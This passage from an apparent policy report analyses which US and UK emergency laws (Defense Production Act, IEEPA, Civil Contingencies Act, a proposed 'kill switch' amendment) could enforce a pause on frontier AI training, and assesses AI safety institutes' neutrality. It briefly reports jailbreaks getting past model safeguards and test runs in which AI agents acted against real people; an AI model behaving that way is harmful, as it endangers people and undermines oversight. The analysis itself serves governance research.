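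The order rested on no published test or threshold, so extending it to every developer would have taken more than sending more letters. Anthropic warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. The warning was self-interested but probably correct, because UK AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested by the end of 2025. Applied consistently, the order's apparent standard would have paused releases across the industry without anyone having decided to declare a pause.

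The order required a licence to export or transfer two finished models, but left Anthropic free to train their successor. It did affect internal use, rather arbitrarily, because it barred staff according to their nationality. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that Anthropic suspended its own access altogether. It cites informal estimates by employees that Mythos had made their research about four times as fast, and another estimate of 1.55 times. If the lower figure applied to all of its research, Anthropic would still have lost the equivalent of about 10 days' work at its old pace (18 × 0.55) during 18 days without the model, while its rivals had no such interruption.

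Export law offers a more general route. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control in a temporary category of its list of restricted items once it has identified the technical features that worry it. Every developer would then know the threshold, and CAISI's tests could help to set it. This would be much closer to a rule fixed beforehand than a private letter to one company is, but the dispute over remote access would remain. It would also be an export control, so a developer that checked its customers' nationality could still sell the model to Americans and keep training the next one.

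## Emergency powers that could turn a finding into an order to stop training

CAISI and UK AISI can find a danger but can't order anyone to stop. Presidents and ministers can order a great deal at short notice, mostly under emergency laws that predate AI. If the two were paired, the institute would certify a danger, and an official who already holds emergency powers would order developers to stop training.

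### From a certificate to an order

The pairing has five steps:

1. The institute certifies the danger. The certificate should say which ability the testers found, in which models, how sure they are, and why rival developers probably have it too. It would have no legal force, so for now an official could simply ignore it.
2. An official decides whether to act. This needs a named person and preferably a deadline. (Officials may have strong reasons to do nothing.)
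3. The official issues the order. This needs a law that covers the activity, and a limit that developers can check before they start. A model's abilities make a poor limit for a stop on training, because nobody can measure them until much of the training is over. Computing power works better, since a developer knows roughly how much a planned run will use.
4. A court reviews the order. Judges need evidence they can examine, which is awkward if the test is classified. A certificate that explains its methods would help the official to show that the order isn't arbitrary.
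5. Somebody lifts the order. This needs an expiry date, and conditions for ending the stop early or renewing it.

To compare the laws, suppose that the institute issues a certificate and the government then bars every developer in the country for 90 days from training any model with more than a stated amount of computing power. Developers may keep selling and using the models they already have.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* examines whether existing American laws could support a permanent system for tracking and licensing frontier models, and concludes that they can't. A 90-day stop would require less legal authority, so existing laws might be better able to support it.

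### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct private industry for national defence. Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done at least 53 times, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

The DPA's latest renewal was very short. President Trump signed a stopgap funding law on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defence production among the authorities the law extended. The draft in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the DPA's expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026, so the Act was still in force in early December but close to expiring. A House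 bill described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would extend it by five years.

Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that 50 U.S.C. 4511(a) contains two kinds of power. The first, which the government uses regularly, requires a company to fill the government's order before anyone else's. The government could order a lot of defensive work from existing models, such as searching hospital software for flaws, but this would stop training only if the work used up nearly all of a developer's computing power.

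The second kind of power goes much further and lets the president make companies accept contracts and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. An order could allocate AI chips and data centres on condition that nobody uses them for a training run above the limit. This would reach every developer with computing power in the United States. The Institute for Law & AI considers a similar scheme, in which only companies that meet licensing requirements would get chips, and calls it unprecedentedly aggressive.

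The Commerce Department's regulations partly support this idea. Under 15 C.F.R. 700.33, an allocation directive can require a company to stop producing an item or to stop using particular facilities. But the regulations also allow allocation only when the supply of something falls short of defence needs, and an order to stop training would not be a response to a shortage.

An order to stop training under the Defense Production Act would likely be challenged on the ground that the Act is about production, not restriction. Critics made that objection to President Biden's 2023 AI order, which used the Act to make developers report on their training and safety tests. The Institute for Law & AI found the argument legally dubious when the government only wanted information, but it seems much stronger against an order under which nobody produces anything. When the government rationed copper and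 aluminium during the Korean War, some civilian factories must have gone short, but the metal went to military production. A stop on training would therefore be easier to defend if it diverted the idle computing power to defensive work.

Courts would probably also apply the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency claiming a power of vast economic and political significance to show that Congress clearly granted it. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. The DPA is explicitly a law for directing the economy, which helps the government, but he argues that demands become harder to defend the less they resemble priority access to existing products, and an order to stop training is very different from that. The government could reply that the doctrine shouldn't apply to national security, a view that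 Justice Brett Kavanaugh has favoured.

A finding about hacking would fit the Act better than one about AI systems speeding up AI research. The legal definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, and federal guidance cited by the Institute for Law & AI extends the Act's main powers to terrorism, cyberattacks, pandemics and catastrophic disasters. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have stretched the definition to subsidise favoured industries. This suggests that a president could claim the finding falls under national defence, but subsidies are a poor precedent for a ban. The administration itself used the Act that autumn to increase the output of oil refineries, as reported in CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026).

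The short renewals are a practical problem. The Act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, and again from October to November 2025. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that agencies can't issue new priority contracts during a lapse, although they can arguably continue under old ones. A 90-day order issued on December 1, 2026 would run until March 1, well past the Act's expiry date that month, and it isn't clear that the order would survive a lapse. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists another temporary extension into early 2027 among the possible outcomes of the December deadline.

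### The part of the Act that does not expire

Section 708 of the DPA lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies to help provide for national defence. Companies that carry out an approved agreement get a defence against antitrust suits. The Institute for Law & AI suggests using the section for agreements to pause training or to set how fast training runs grow. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the section (as 50 U.S.C. 4558) among four provisions that the act's expiry date doesn't affect.

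A voluntary agreement looks like the most promising route in the DPA. Developers could agree in advance to stop whenever CAISI certified a specified danger, and the president's approval would ease the antitrust problem that worries Felstead. This route also mostly avoids the major questions doctrine, because the statute clearly covers agreements and nobody is compelling the companies. But each developer would have to consent, and any that refused could keep training. The administration would also have to approve the agreement before CAISI issued any certificate.

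The Act could also help with certification, because section 705 lets the government demand information. Biden's since-rescinded order used that section to require reports. A new order could require the same reports and direct them to CAISI, although section 705 expires with the rest of the Act.

### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the basis for most American sanctions. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. He may then block or prohibit a long list of dealings, including the "use" of property, if a foreign country or foreign national has any interest in it.

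Both conditions cause trouble for the sample order. If the danger is a model that an American company is training in Texas, the threat comes from inside the country. The government could answer that foreign spies will steal the model or foreign criminals will use it. That might be enough for a finding about hacking, but it would be much less convincing if CAISI had certified that the developer could lose control of the model.

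The government would also have to find a foreign interest in each developer's chips, data centres or models. A foreign investor or customer might provide one, because the government has traditionally interpreted "interest" broadly. But the order might not cover a developer with purely American owners and equipment, in which case it wouldn't bind the whole industry.

The tariff case makes a broad interpretation of IEEPA risky. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that a power to "regulate" imports includes a power to tax them, although taxing imports is a familiar way to regulate them. A domestic ban on training would require an even broader reading. IEEPA also bars the president from regulating the import or export of "informational materials", and federal judges relied partly on that exception when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok in 2020. A developer could claim that a model's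 weights or answers are informational materials. This would be a better defence against a ban on foreign access than against an order to stop training, because training exports nothing.

The Institute for Law & AI counts IEEPA among the more promising laws for overseeing AI in general. It is probably promising against foreign developers, since a president could use it, for instance, to keep a Chinese model off American servers. That would complement a domestic order to stop training but not replace it.

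### Section 606(c) of the Communications Act

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close radio stations, or have the government take them over with compensation, after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public peril or another national emergency. The section also mentions devices "capable of emitting electromagnetic radiations" between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz. AI chips run at a gigahertz or two and leak some radiation in that range, so the section might appear to cover a data centre.

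The rest of the sentence seems to defeat this argument. The power to close a device covers only devices suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles, and an AI chip is useless for that. The president may also suspend or amend the communications regulator's rules for anything that emits radiation, including its limits on leakage from computers. A president might try to tighten those limits so that large AI clusters breached them, but a court would probably see this as a pretext.

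The next subsection, 606(d), lets the president close facilities for wire communication, but only in a war or under threat of one. Disconnecting a data centre would stop its customers from reaching a model, but it might not stop a training run entirely inside the building. The Institute for Law & AI ranks section 606(c) among the less promising laws, and it looks close to useless for stopping training.

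### Export controls

The government can impose export controls quickly, as the June 2026 letter to Anthropic showed, but training a model in the United States isn't an export. Barring foreign staff from access to controlled weights would slow some training teams but would hardly affect a developer that employed only Americans.

15 C.F.R. 744.6 comes closer to allowing an order to stop training. It requires Americans to get a licence to "support" the making of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, or the military intelligence of certain countries. The Institute for Law & AI points out that "support" includes any work that a person knows may assist those ends, and that the Commerce Department can impose the requirement by letter. In theory, the department could write to every developer and claim that training above the limit supports weapons-making and so needs a licence.

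A developer would reply that it is building a general-purpose product and has no particular weapons programme in mind. That reply seems right in nearly every case. If knowing that someone might misuse a product counted as support, much of the chemical industry would need licences too. A court would very likely ask for clearer language from Congress.

### Free speech and the courts' timetable

A developer could also challenge an order under any of these laws by arguing that a stop on training violates the First Amendment, because training involves choices about what a model will say. Rozenshtein considers the question unsettled. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some algorithmic curation is protected expression, though several justices were sceptical about how far that protection extends.

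Rozenshtein discusses a different demand, that a company retrain its model without safeguards, which would arguably force it to express values it rejects. An order to stop training wouldn't force anyone to express anything. If the order limited computing power, it would also apply regardless of what the model would say, and courts are fairly tolerant of such neutral rules when they serve an important purpose. A limit based on what the model can tell people, such as how to grow a pathogen, would look more like a ban on particular content. Still, the order would stop developers before they had published anything, and American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints on speech.

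A developer could wait days or many months for a court ruling. Rozenshtein expects a company that receives a compulsory DPA order to comply under protest, because disobedience is a crime, and to immediately request a temporary restraining order, which courts sometimes grant within days. The Supreme Court can also act quickly. It ruled against President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills on June 2, 1952, 55 days after he seized them on April 8. But Trump's emergency tariffs remained in force for about a year before the Court struck them down.

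The result might therefore depend on the first judge, because even an unlawful order could run its full 90 days if that judge declined to block it. The judge would weigh the developers' losses against the danger to the public, and the institute's certificate would probably matter most at this step.

### Britain's Civil Contingencies Act

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is broader than any of the American laws. Part 2 lets the government make emergency regulations by an order of the King in Council, or lets a senior minister make them alone if waiting for that order would cause serious delay. The regulations can do almost anything that an Act of Parliament can, including banning specified activities. A 90-day stop on training would fall well within these powers.

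The power is hard to invoke. The Act requires an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or, through war or terrorism, national security. Threats to human welfare include loss of life and disruption of energy, money, communications or health services. The emergency must have occurred, be occurring or be "about to occur", the need to act must be urgent, and existing law must be inadequate or too slow.

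Suppose UK AISI certified that a new model could shut down hospital networks. A minister could say that the model's existence is a situation that threatens human welfare. The developer could answer that nothing is about to occur until somebody uses the model, and that a ban on training the next model does nothing about the existing one. The second point is harder to answer, because the regulations must be appropriate and proportionate to the emergency, and an order to stop training would leave the certified model running.

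Britain has no major questions doctrine, and the right to free expression in the European Convention on Human Rights allows restrictions necessary for national security or public safety. But the courts can quash emergency regulations that go beyond the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 or breach human rights. The regulations also lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, so a 90-day stop would need three sets in a row. No government has used these powers, even during the Covid-19 pandemic.

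An order would also stop very few training runs. The largest American developers can train in the United States, where British regulations don't apply. Google DeepMind is based in London, so a ban might prevent its staff there from working on a large run, but Google could perhaps move the work to California.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

This Bill, before Parliament in 2026, would update British rules on protecting essential networks. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* explains that the rules would cover data centres that can supply at least 1 megawatt to computing equipment, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the centre only for itself. A centre capable of frontier training would easily qualify. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would supervise it.

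Part 4 lets the Secretary of State give directions for national security purposes to the organisations that the Bill regulates. A developer isn't one of them merely because it trains models, but the operator of its data centre would be, so the sample order would have to go to operators. Even then, it is doubtful that the power covers the order, because the Bill is meant to keep networks secure and running, for example by having an operator eject an intruder. Cancelling a customer's training run because the finished model might be dangerous probably doesn't serve that purpose, unless the run itself threatened the network. An operator could ask a court to review the direction on that ground.

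Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tried to add a more explicit power. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) gives the text. Regulations could allow the Secretary of State to shut down data centres, or AI systems that they use or deploy, as a last resort. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that:

- an attack or failure has compromised one or more of the networks the Bill protects;
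- the use or operation of a deployed AI system has caused or contributed to it;
- it poses a catastrophic risk, for example to critical infrastructure, national security or human life.

The amendment covers practical matters that the older laws do not. Operators would have to install shutdown equipment, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular exercises. The minister would have to explain a shutdown to Parliament within seven days. Before reopening a data centre, its operator would have to report the incident and take steps to prevent another.

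Under the amendment, the minister could stop training only after a deployed system had caused an emergency, by closing whole data centres and any training inside them. An alarming test result would never be enough. A system counts as deployed only if a substantial number of people in Britain, or providers of essential services, can use it, so a model still in training can't trigger the power by itself. This is narrower than the use described by Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, the campaign group behind the amendment, who said the power would help if somebody were developing superintelligent AI on British soil, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

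UK AISI has no role in the clause either. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records a separate amendment that would have required the national cyber-incident team to send UK AISI, within 72 hours, technical information about any incident that materially involved AI. Together, the two amendments would have given the institute evidence from real incidents and a minister the power to order a shutdown.

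### What happened to the amendment

Eleven MPs supported Sobel's clause, including an independent and members of Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, but the government did not endorse it. It was among the amendments before the Commons on June 16. Peers were asking for a similar power in September, so the clause apparently didn't become part of the Bill.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, tabled the new version. He wanted what he called a democratically accountable means of halting a runaway system, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. The government rejected the idea within weeks. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere.

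This is a good argument against expecting much from a British stop on training, but a weaker one against an emergency switch, which might still protect British hospitals from a system running in a British data centre. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports a different reservation, that Britain also needs to rely less on foreign technology. A country that depends on American models for essential services would find it painful to turn them off.

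The Bill was still in the House of Lords that autumn. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* counts 64 government amendments. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes one, tabled on October 19, that aims to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Detailed rules would follow after consultation with industry. A critical article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), says the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Inspection and testing could improve the certificate, but they don't amount to an order to stop training.

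### Whether the pairing is worth having

The best argument for using an official's existing power is speed, because the official could act within days of a certificate, while a new regulator would take years to set up. The official is also accountable to voters or Parliament in a way that a testing team isn't, which seems right for a decision that could cost companies billions. The institute can remain a research body, which might help it keep developers' cooperation, though presumably not much if everyone expected an order to follow.

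The mere possibility of an order may also be useful. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military appeals court, as saying that potential authority is sometimes leverage enough. A president who could plausibly invoke the DPA might persuade developers to sign a section 708 agreement.

But the government can use that leverage for other purposes too. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic because the company would not let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. This gives developers reason to doubt that an emergency order would be based only on the institute's evidence.

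The pairing also cannot work as a true trigger, because a trigger's rule has to be fixed beforehand and the order is discretionary. A president could announce that a particular finding will always lead to an order, and then change his mind. English law forbids ministers from binding themselves completely in advance on how they will use a discretionary power, so a minister would have to consider each case on its merits. Developers could therefore never be certain that a certificate would stop their rivals unless new legislation made the order automatic.

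People sometimes object that emergency powers are too short-lived for a serious pause. This is true in Britain but hardly in America:

| Power | Who gives the order | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| DPA allocation | The president or a department acting for him | None on the order, but the Act itself keeps expiring |
| IEEPA | The president | One year, which he can renew indefinitely |
| Section 606(c) | The president | None |
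| Export licence requirement | The Commerce Department | None |
| Civil Contingencies Act | The King in Council or a senior minister | 30 days, or 7 without Parliament's approval |
| Sobel's amendment (not adopted) | The Secretary of State | None, but a report to Parliament within 7 days |

In the United States, a stop meant for 90 days could continue indefinitely, which gives developers another reason to fight it in court. Presidents have renewed the emergency over Iran every year since 1979. An amendment proposed in Congress in June 2026 would limit control of civilian markets under the Defense Production Act to one year, with a possible extension of 180 days (House Rules Committee, 2026).

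The weak legal footing seems the most serious problem. Of the American powers, only allocation under the Defense Production Act could plausibly cover every developer's training, and a court would probably strike down the order unless it also directed computing power to some defence need. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act provides firmer legal authority but covers much less training. An official could probably still stop training across the American industry for a few weeks before a judge intervened. If the developers accepted that the danger was real, that might be long enough to negotiate a voluntary agreement.

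## Neutrality and the duty to help national industry

A developer that loses money in a pause will want to know whether the institute that called for it had another motive. The question is fair for CAISI and UK AISI, because both belong to governments that want their own countries to benefit from AI.

### Four things "neutral" can mean

- *Between companies.* The institute applies the same tests and thresholds to every developer, and no company gains or suffers because of its politics or its government contracts.
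- *Between countries.* The institute judges an American model and a Chinese one by the same standard.
- *Between speed and caution.* The institute does not start out wanting AI development to go faster or slower.
- *Between political parties.* The institute's findings would be the same under either party, and supporters of both would believe them.

A body can be neutral in one sense and not another. An institute told to keep its country ahead could still treat domestic companies alike. An international body staffed by people who think AI should be stopped could treat countries and companies fairly but still call for a pause too readily.

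Neutrality between speed and caution is the hardest to pin down, because any trigger needs a threshold. A pause is worth declaring when the probability that it is needed exceeds *C*/(*C* + *L*), where *C* is the cost of a needless pause and *L* is the loss from wrongly carrying on. If *L* is 20 and *C* is 10, the threshold is one third. If a minister tells the institute to add 10 to *C* for the loss of the national lead, the threshold rises to one half. The institute could stay neutral by reporting the probability and letting others set *C* and *L*, or by applying a threshold that others set in advance.

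### What the mandates say

The American mandate openly favours the United States. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), which turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI, gives CAISI some tasks that any testing body might have, such as measuring whether models can help with hacking or chemical weapons. But CAISI must also "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help ensure "U.S. dominance" of international AI standards. It assesses the capabilities of both American and "adversary" systems, but the instruction to look for back doors and malign foreign influence mentions only the adversaries' systems.

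If the European Commission recalled an American model, CAISI might therefore have to argue against the recall. It could also be expected to resist a pause called by a foreign institute.

The statement also leans towards speed. Lutnick said that CAISI would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" and that security standards would no longer limit innovators, although their systems would still have to meet them. In an opinion piece the next day, Carvao (2025) called this language somewhat contradictory. A month later, Carvao described the change as a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

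CAISI is also supposed to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. These examples don't include loss of control, which is hard to demonstrate because it mostly concerns future models. The list isn't exhaustive, so CAISI could study loss of control, but an official could easily say that a forecast falls outside CAISI's job.

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025, and announced a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research organisation. Khlaaf (2025), the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, warned that superficial testing in the name of security could clear models for military use before they were ready. The new name doesn't seem to have narrowed the work much, since UK AISI was still warning the prime minister about loss of control in November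 2026.

The institute's place in government is probably a bigger problem. Its parent department both promotes and tests AI, and Hersey judged in March 2026 that national AI capability and economic growth had overtaken safety as the government's stated priority. A minister who receives an alarming finding about a company might also be trying to attract investment from it.

The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on October 4, 2026, has a similar mixture of aims. The task force, under director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, is to organise federal work on AI so that America stays in the lead, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It must also protect the interests of all Americans, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

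The Force has 120 days, or until about the start of February 2027, to examine risks as well as opportunities and recommend a role for the government. It is also expected to look at how companies report AI-related hacks and other incidents, which could help an institute. But STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) quotes Clayton as saying that "the risk of not being first is high". He may be right, but an official who believes this will put a high value on *C*, and CAISI's findings may have to pass through officials like him.

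### Testing one's own partners

Both governments also work with the companies they test. CAISI is the industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government, and its agreements cover joint research and voluntary product improvements as well as testing. Anthropic has promised staff and computing power for the testers' research, and Google DeepMind gives British scientists priority access to some of its models. Governments also buy from AI companies. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

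This could make testers hesitate to publish a finding if they would lose computing power or early access as a result. It also gives a partner more chances to explain away a bad result than a developer without an agreement would have. Khlaaf argues that safety evaluation must be insulated from industry partnerships.

Completely insulating testers from developers would make testing harder, because testers learn a great deal from developers' engineers and need their help to see a model with its safeguards off. UK AISI has also published results that embarrassed its partners, including the July 2026 runs in which agents built on OpenAI and Anthropic models acted against real people. A modest version of Khlaaf's proposal would assign negotiating the partnerships and approving the findings to different people.

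### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

CAISI's publications are the best test of neutrality between countries. The president's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. By the end of July 2026 it had issued at least five such reports, the last one jointly with UK AISI.

| Chinese model | Published | American models used for comparison | A finding against it | A finding in its favour |
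|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models | Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000% since January |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | Asked in Chinese, it agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points | It beat all three American models on one mathematics test |
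| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | It was about 8 months behind the frontier | It was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on 5 of 7 benchmarks |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and others | It never refused on 10 tasks that involved writing exploits | No publicly available attack managed to hijack it |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Not named | It never gained full control of the target in 41 exploit tasks; the best American models did so in 20 on average | It finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts |

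The first report reads like advertising in places. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quotes Lutnick's conclusion that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) highlighted the label "adversary AI". The later reports are drier and include findings unfavorable to American companies. In 2025 CAISI found that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was usually cheaper.

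The measurements themselves look fair. For the V4 report, CAISI (2026) chose its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, and combined the scores with a method from exam testing. Each model *i* has an ability θ, each task *j* has a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

$$p_{ij}=\sigma(\theta_i-\delta_j)$$

where σ is the logistic function. The formula takes no account of who made the model. On the resulting scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800. As 400 points mean ten times the odds of success, GPT-5.5 had about 14 times V4's odds on any given task.

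DeepSeek's own figures put V4 only about two months behind. CAISI's estimate seems more trustworthy, because DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained on two of the benchmarks CAISI used. CAISI also took some care to show Chinese models at their best. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that the testers used the developer's own prompt for mathematics because scores were 5–10% lower without it.

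Outside estimates also provide a partial check on CAISI's findings. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability as level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. UK AISI estimated the gap for open-weight models at four to seven months. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, that range also fits the Kimi K3 results.

The comparison of safeguards is a little less even. CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with the developers' filters on. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may add to its online service, and it acknowledges that testing the online version might give different results. This is reasonable for a model that anybody can download, but it doesn't measure how well Z.ai safeguards its own service. The Kimi K3 report states that the model's safeguards did not stop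 it from attempting cyberattacks, but it gives no matching result for American models, because the testers had switched off those models' filters to measure maximum ability.

Some of the questions were also one-sided. In its report on Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI measured how far models agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points. GPT-5 took the same test, but a model that repeated every US government claim would have passed it easily.

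The standards differ most on publication. In June 2026, officials reportedly stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, but the reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out in July, so the ban seems to have exempted Chinese models. The reports use American models mainly for comparison, and the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) does not name them. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives the averages on the exploit benchmark as 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 76.2% for the "unnamed" American models.

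The institutes reported that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. America is ahead if these scores are treated as a national contest, but if hacking ability were the trigger for a pause, the American models would set it off first. A low score isn't fully reassuring for an open-weight model, since users can remove its safeguards, but an institute that reports a dangerous ability as a national lead isn't well prepared to call for a pause.

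The competitive reading has political support. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a report on Chinese open-weight models. Its first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative".

### The administration's conflict with Anthropic

The American government has a poor record of neutrality between companies, though the evidence is more about the government CAISI answers to than about CAISI itself. In a contract dispute, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. After the talks failed, the government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws in March 2026, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The designation allowed the government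 to stop defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

Anthropic challenged both designations, and the courts split:

- In August a federal judge in California ruled for the company on the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that she called it "unlawful retaliation". The judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking out about the use of AI.
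- On September 25 the appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713 by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing authorised work. Anthropic has challenged this ruling.

The second ruling does not clear the government of retaliating. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no quarrel" with the California conclusions, but thought the law depended on what Anthropic does, regardless of its reasons. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the government could now use the law against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions hinder it.

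The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is weaker evidence of bias. It applied only to Anthropic, even though rival models could apparently find the same flaws. But the warning was about Anthropic's model, and Anthropic had refused a voluntary pause, whereas OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 when asked.

CAISI kept working with Anthropic throughout, and nothing suggests that its testers rated the company's models unfairly. But a developer would be obeying the government as a whole, not only CAISI. If CAISI found a danger in Claude, Anthropic could reasonably wonder whether the president's anger had played a part. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, also sits on the Super Intelligence Force while his department is in court against Anthropic.

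The same administration took Anthropic's side against a foreign rival. In July the White House claimed that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by training it on Fable's answers. Some experts were sceptical, according to Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI*. A government can apparently be hostile to one of its own companies and still favour it over a Chinese one.

### Whether a competitive mandate could help

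An institute with a duty to help national industry might be more believable when it calls for a pause, because the call goes against its interest. The earlier invented example about false alarms shows how much this could matter. Each model gets ten runs, with a success rate of 20% for tolerable models and 50% for dangerous ones. A cautious institute calls for a pause after three successes, and a reluctant one waits for six.

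| | Cautious institute | Reluctant institute |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a call if the model is dangerous | 95% | 38% |
| Chance of a call if the model is tolerable | 32% | 0.6% |
| Ratio of the two | About 3 | About 60 |

A call from the reluctant institute is thus much stronger evidence of danger. But that institute stays silent about 62% of the dangerous models, so its silence is very weak evidence that a model is safe. If a missed danger would be much worse than a needless pause, the more reliable calls do not make up for the missed dangers.

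The argument also works only when a pause would hurt the institute's own side. A finding against a Chinese model gains no extra credibility from coming from CAISI. A call for a worldwide pause might not hurt American interests either, because a pause that bound everyone would preserve an American lead of several months, which Chinese developers would surely notice.

A focus on national security may also draw support from both parties. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, as saying that CAISI kept its predecessor's core mission because lawmakers, industry and the public supported it. That seems plausible, since tests for cyberweapons are easier to defend to a sceptical senator than tests for whether AI might escape human control.

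But a government that supports testing may not support a pause. Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. His commerce secretary introduced CAISI with an attack on "censorship and regulations". Voters who dislike the administration may doubt a CAISI finding for that reason alone. A security focus could also make agreement with China harder, since each side would expect the other's findings to serve its own defence policy.

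### Whether Britain is better placed

Most frontier developers are based outside Britain, so UK AISI has less reason than CAISI to protect them. It has published unflattering results about OpenAI and Anthropic by name, which is decent evidence of neutrality between companies. It may have more reason to protect Google DeepMind, which is based in London and has a wide partnership with the British government.

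Being a bystander could bias UK AISI towards caution. Britain would suffer from an AI catastrophe like everyone else, but American companies and their investors would bear most of the cost of a needless pause. *C* in the formula is therefore smaller for Britain, so a pause could look worthwhile to a British minister at a lower probability than it would to an American official. American developers might then discount a British call just as Chinese developers would discount an American one.

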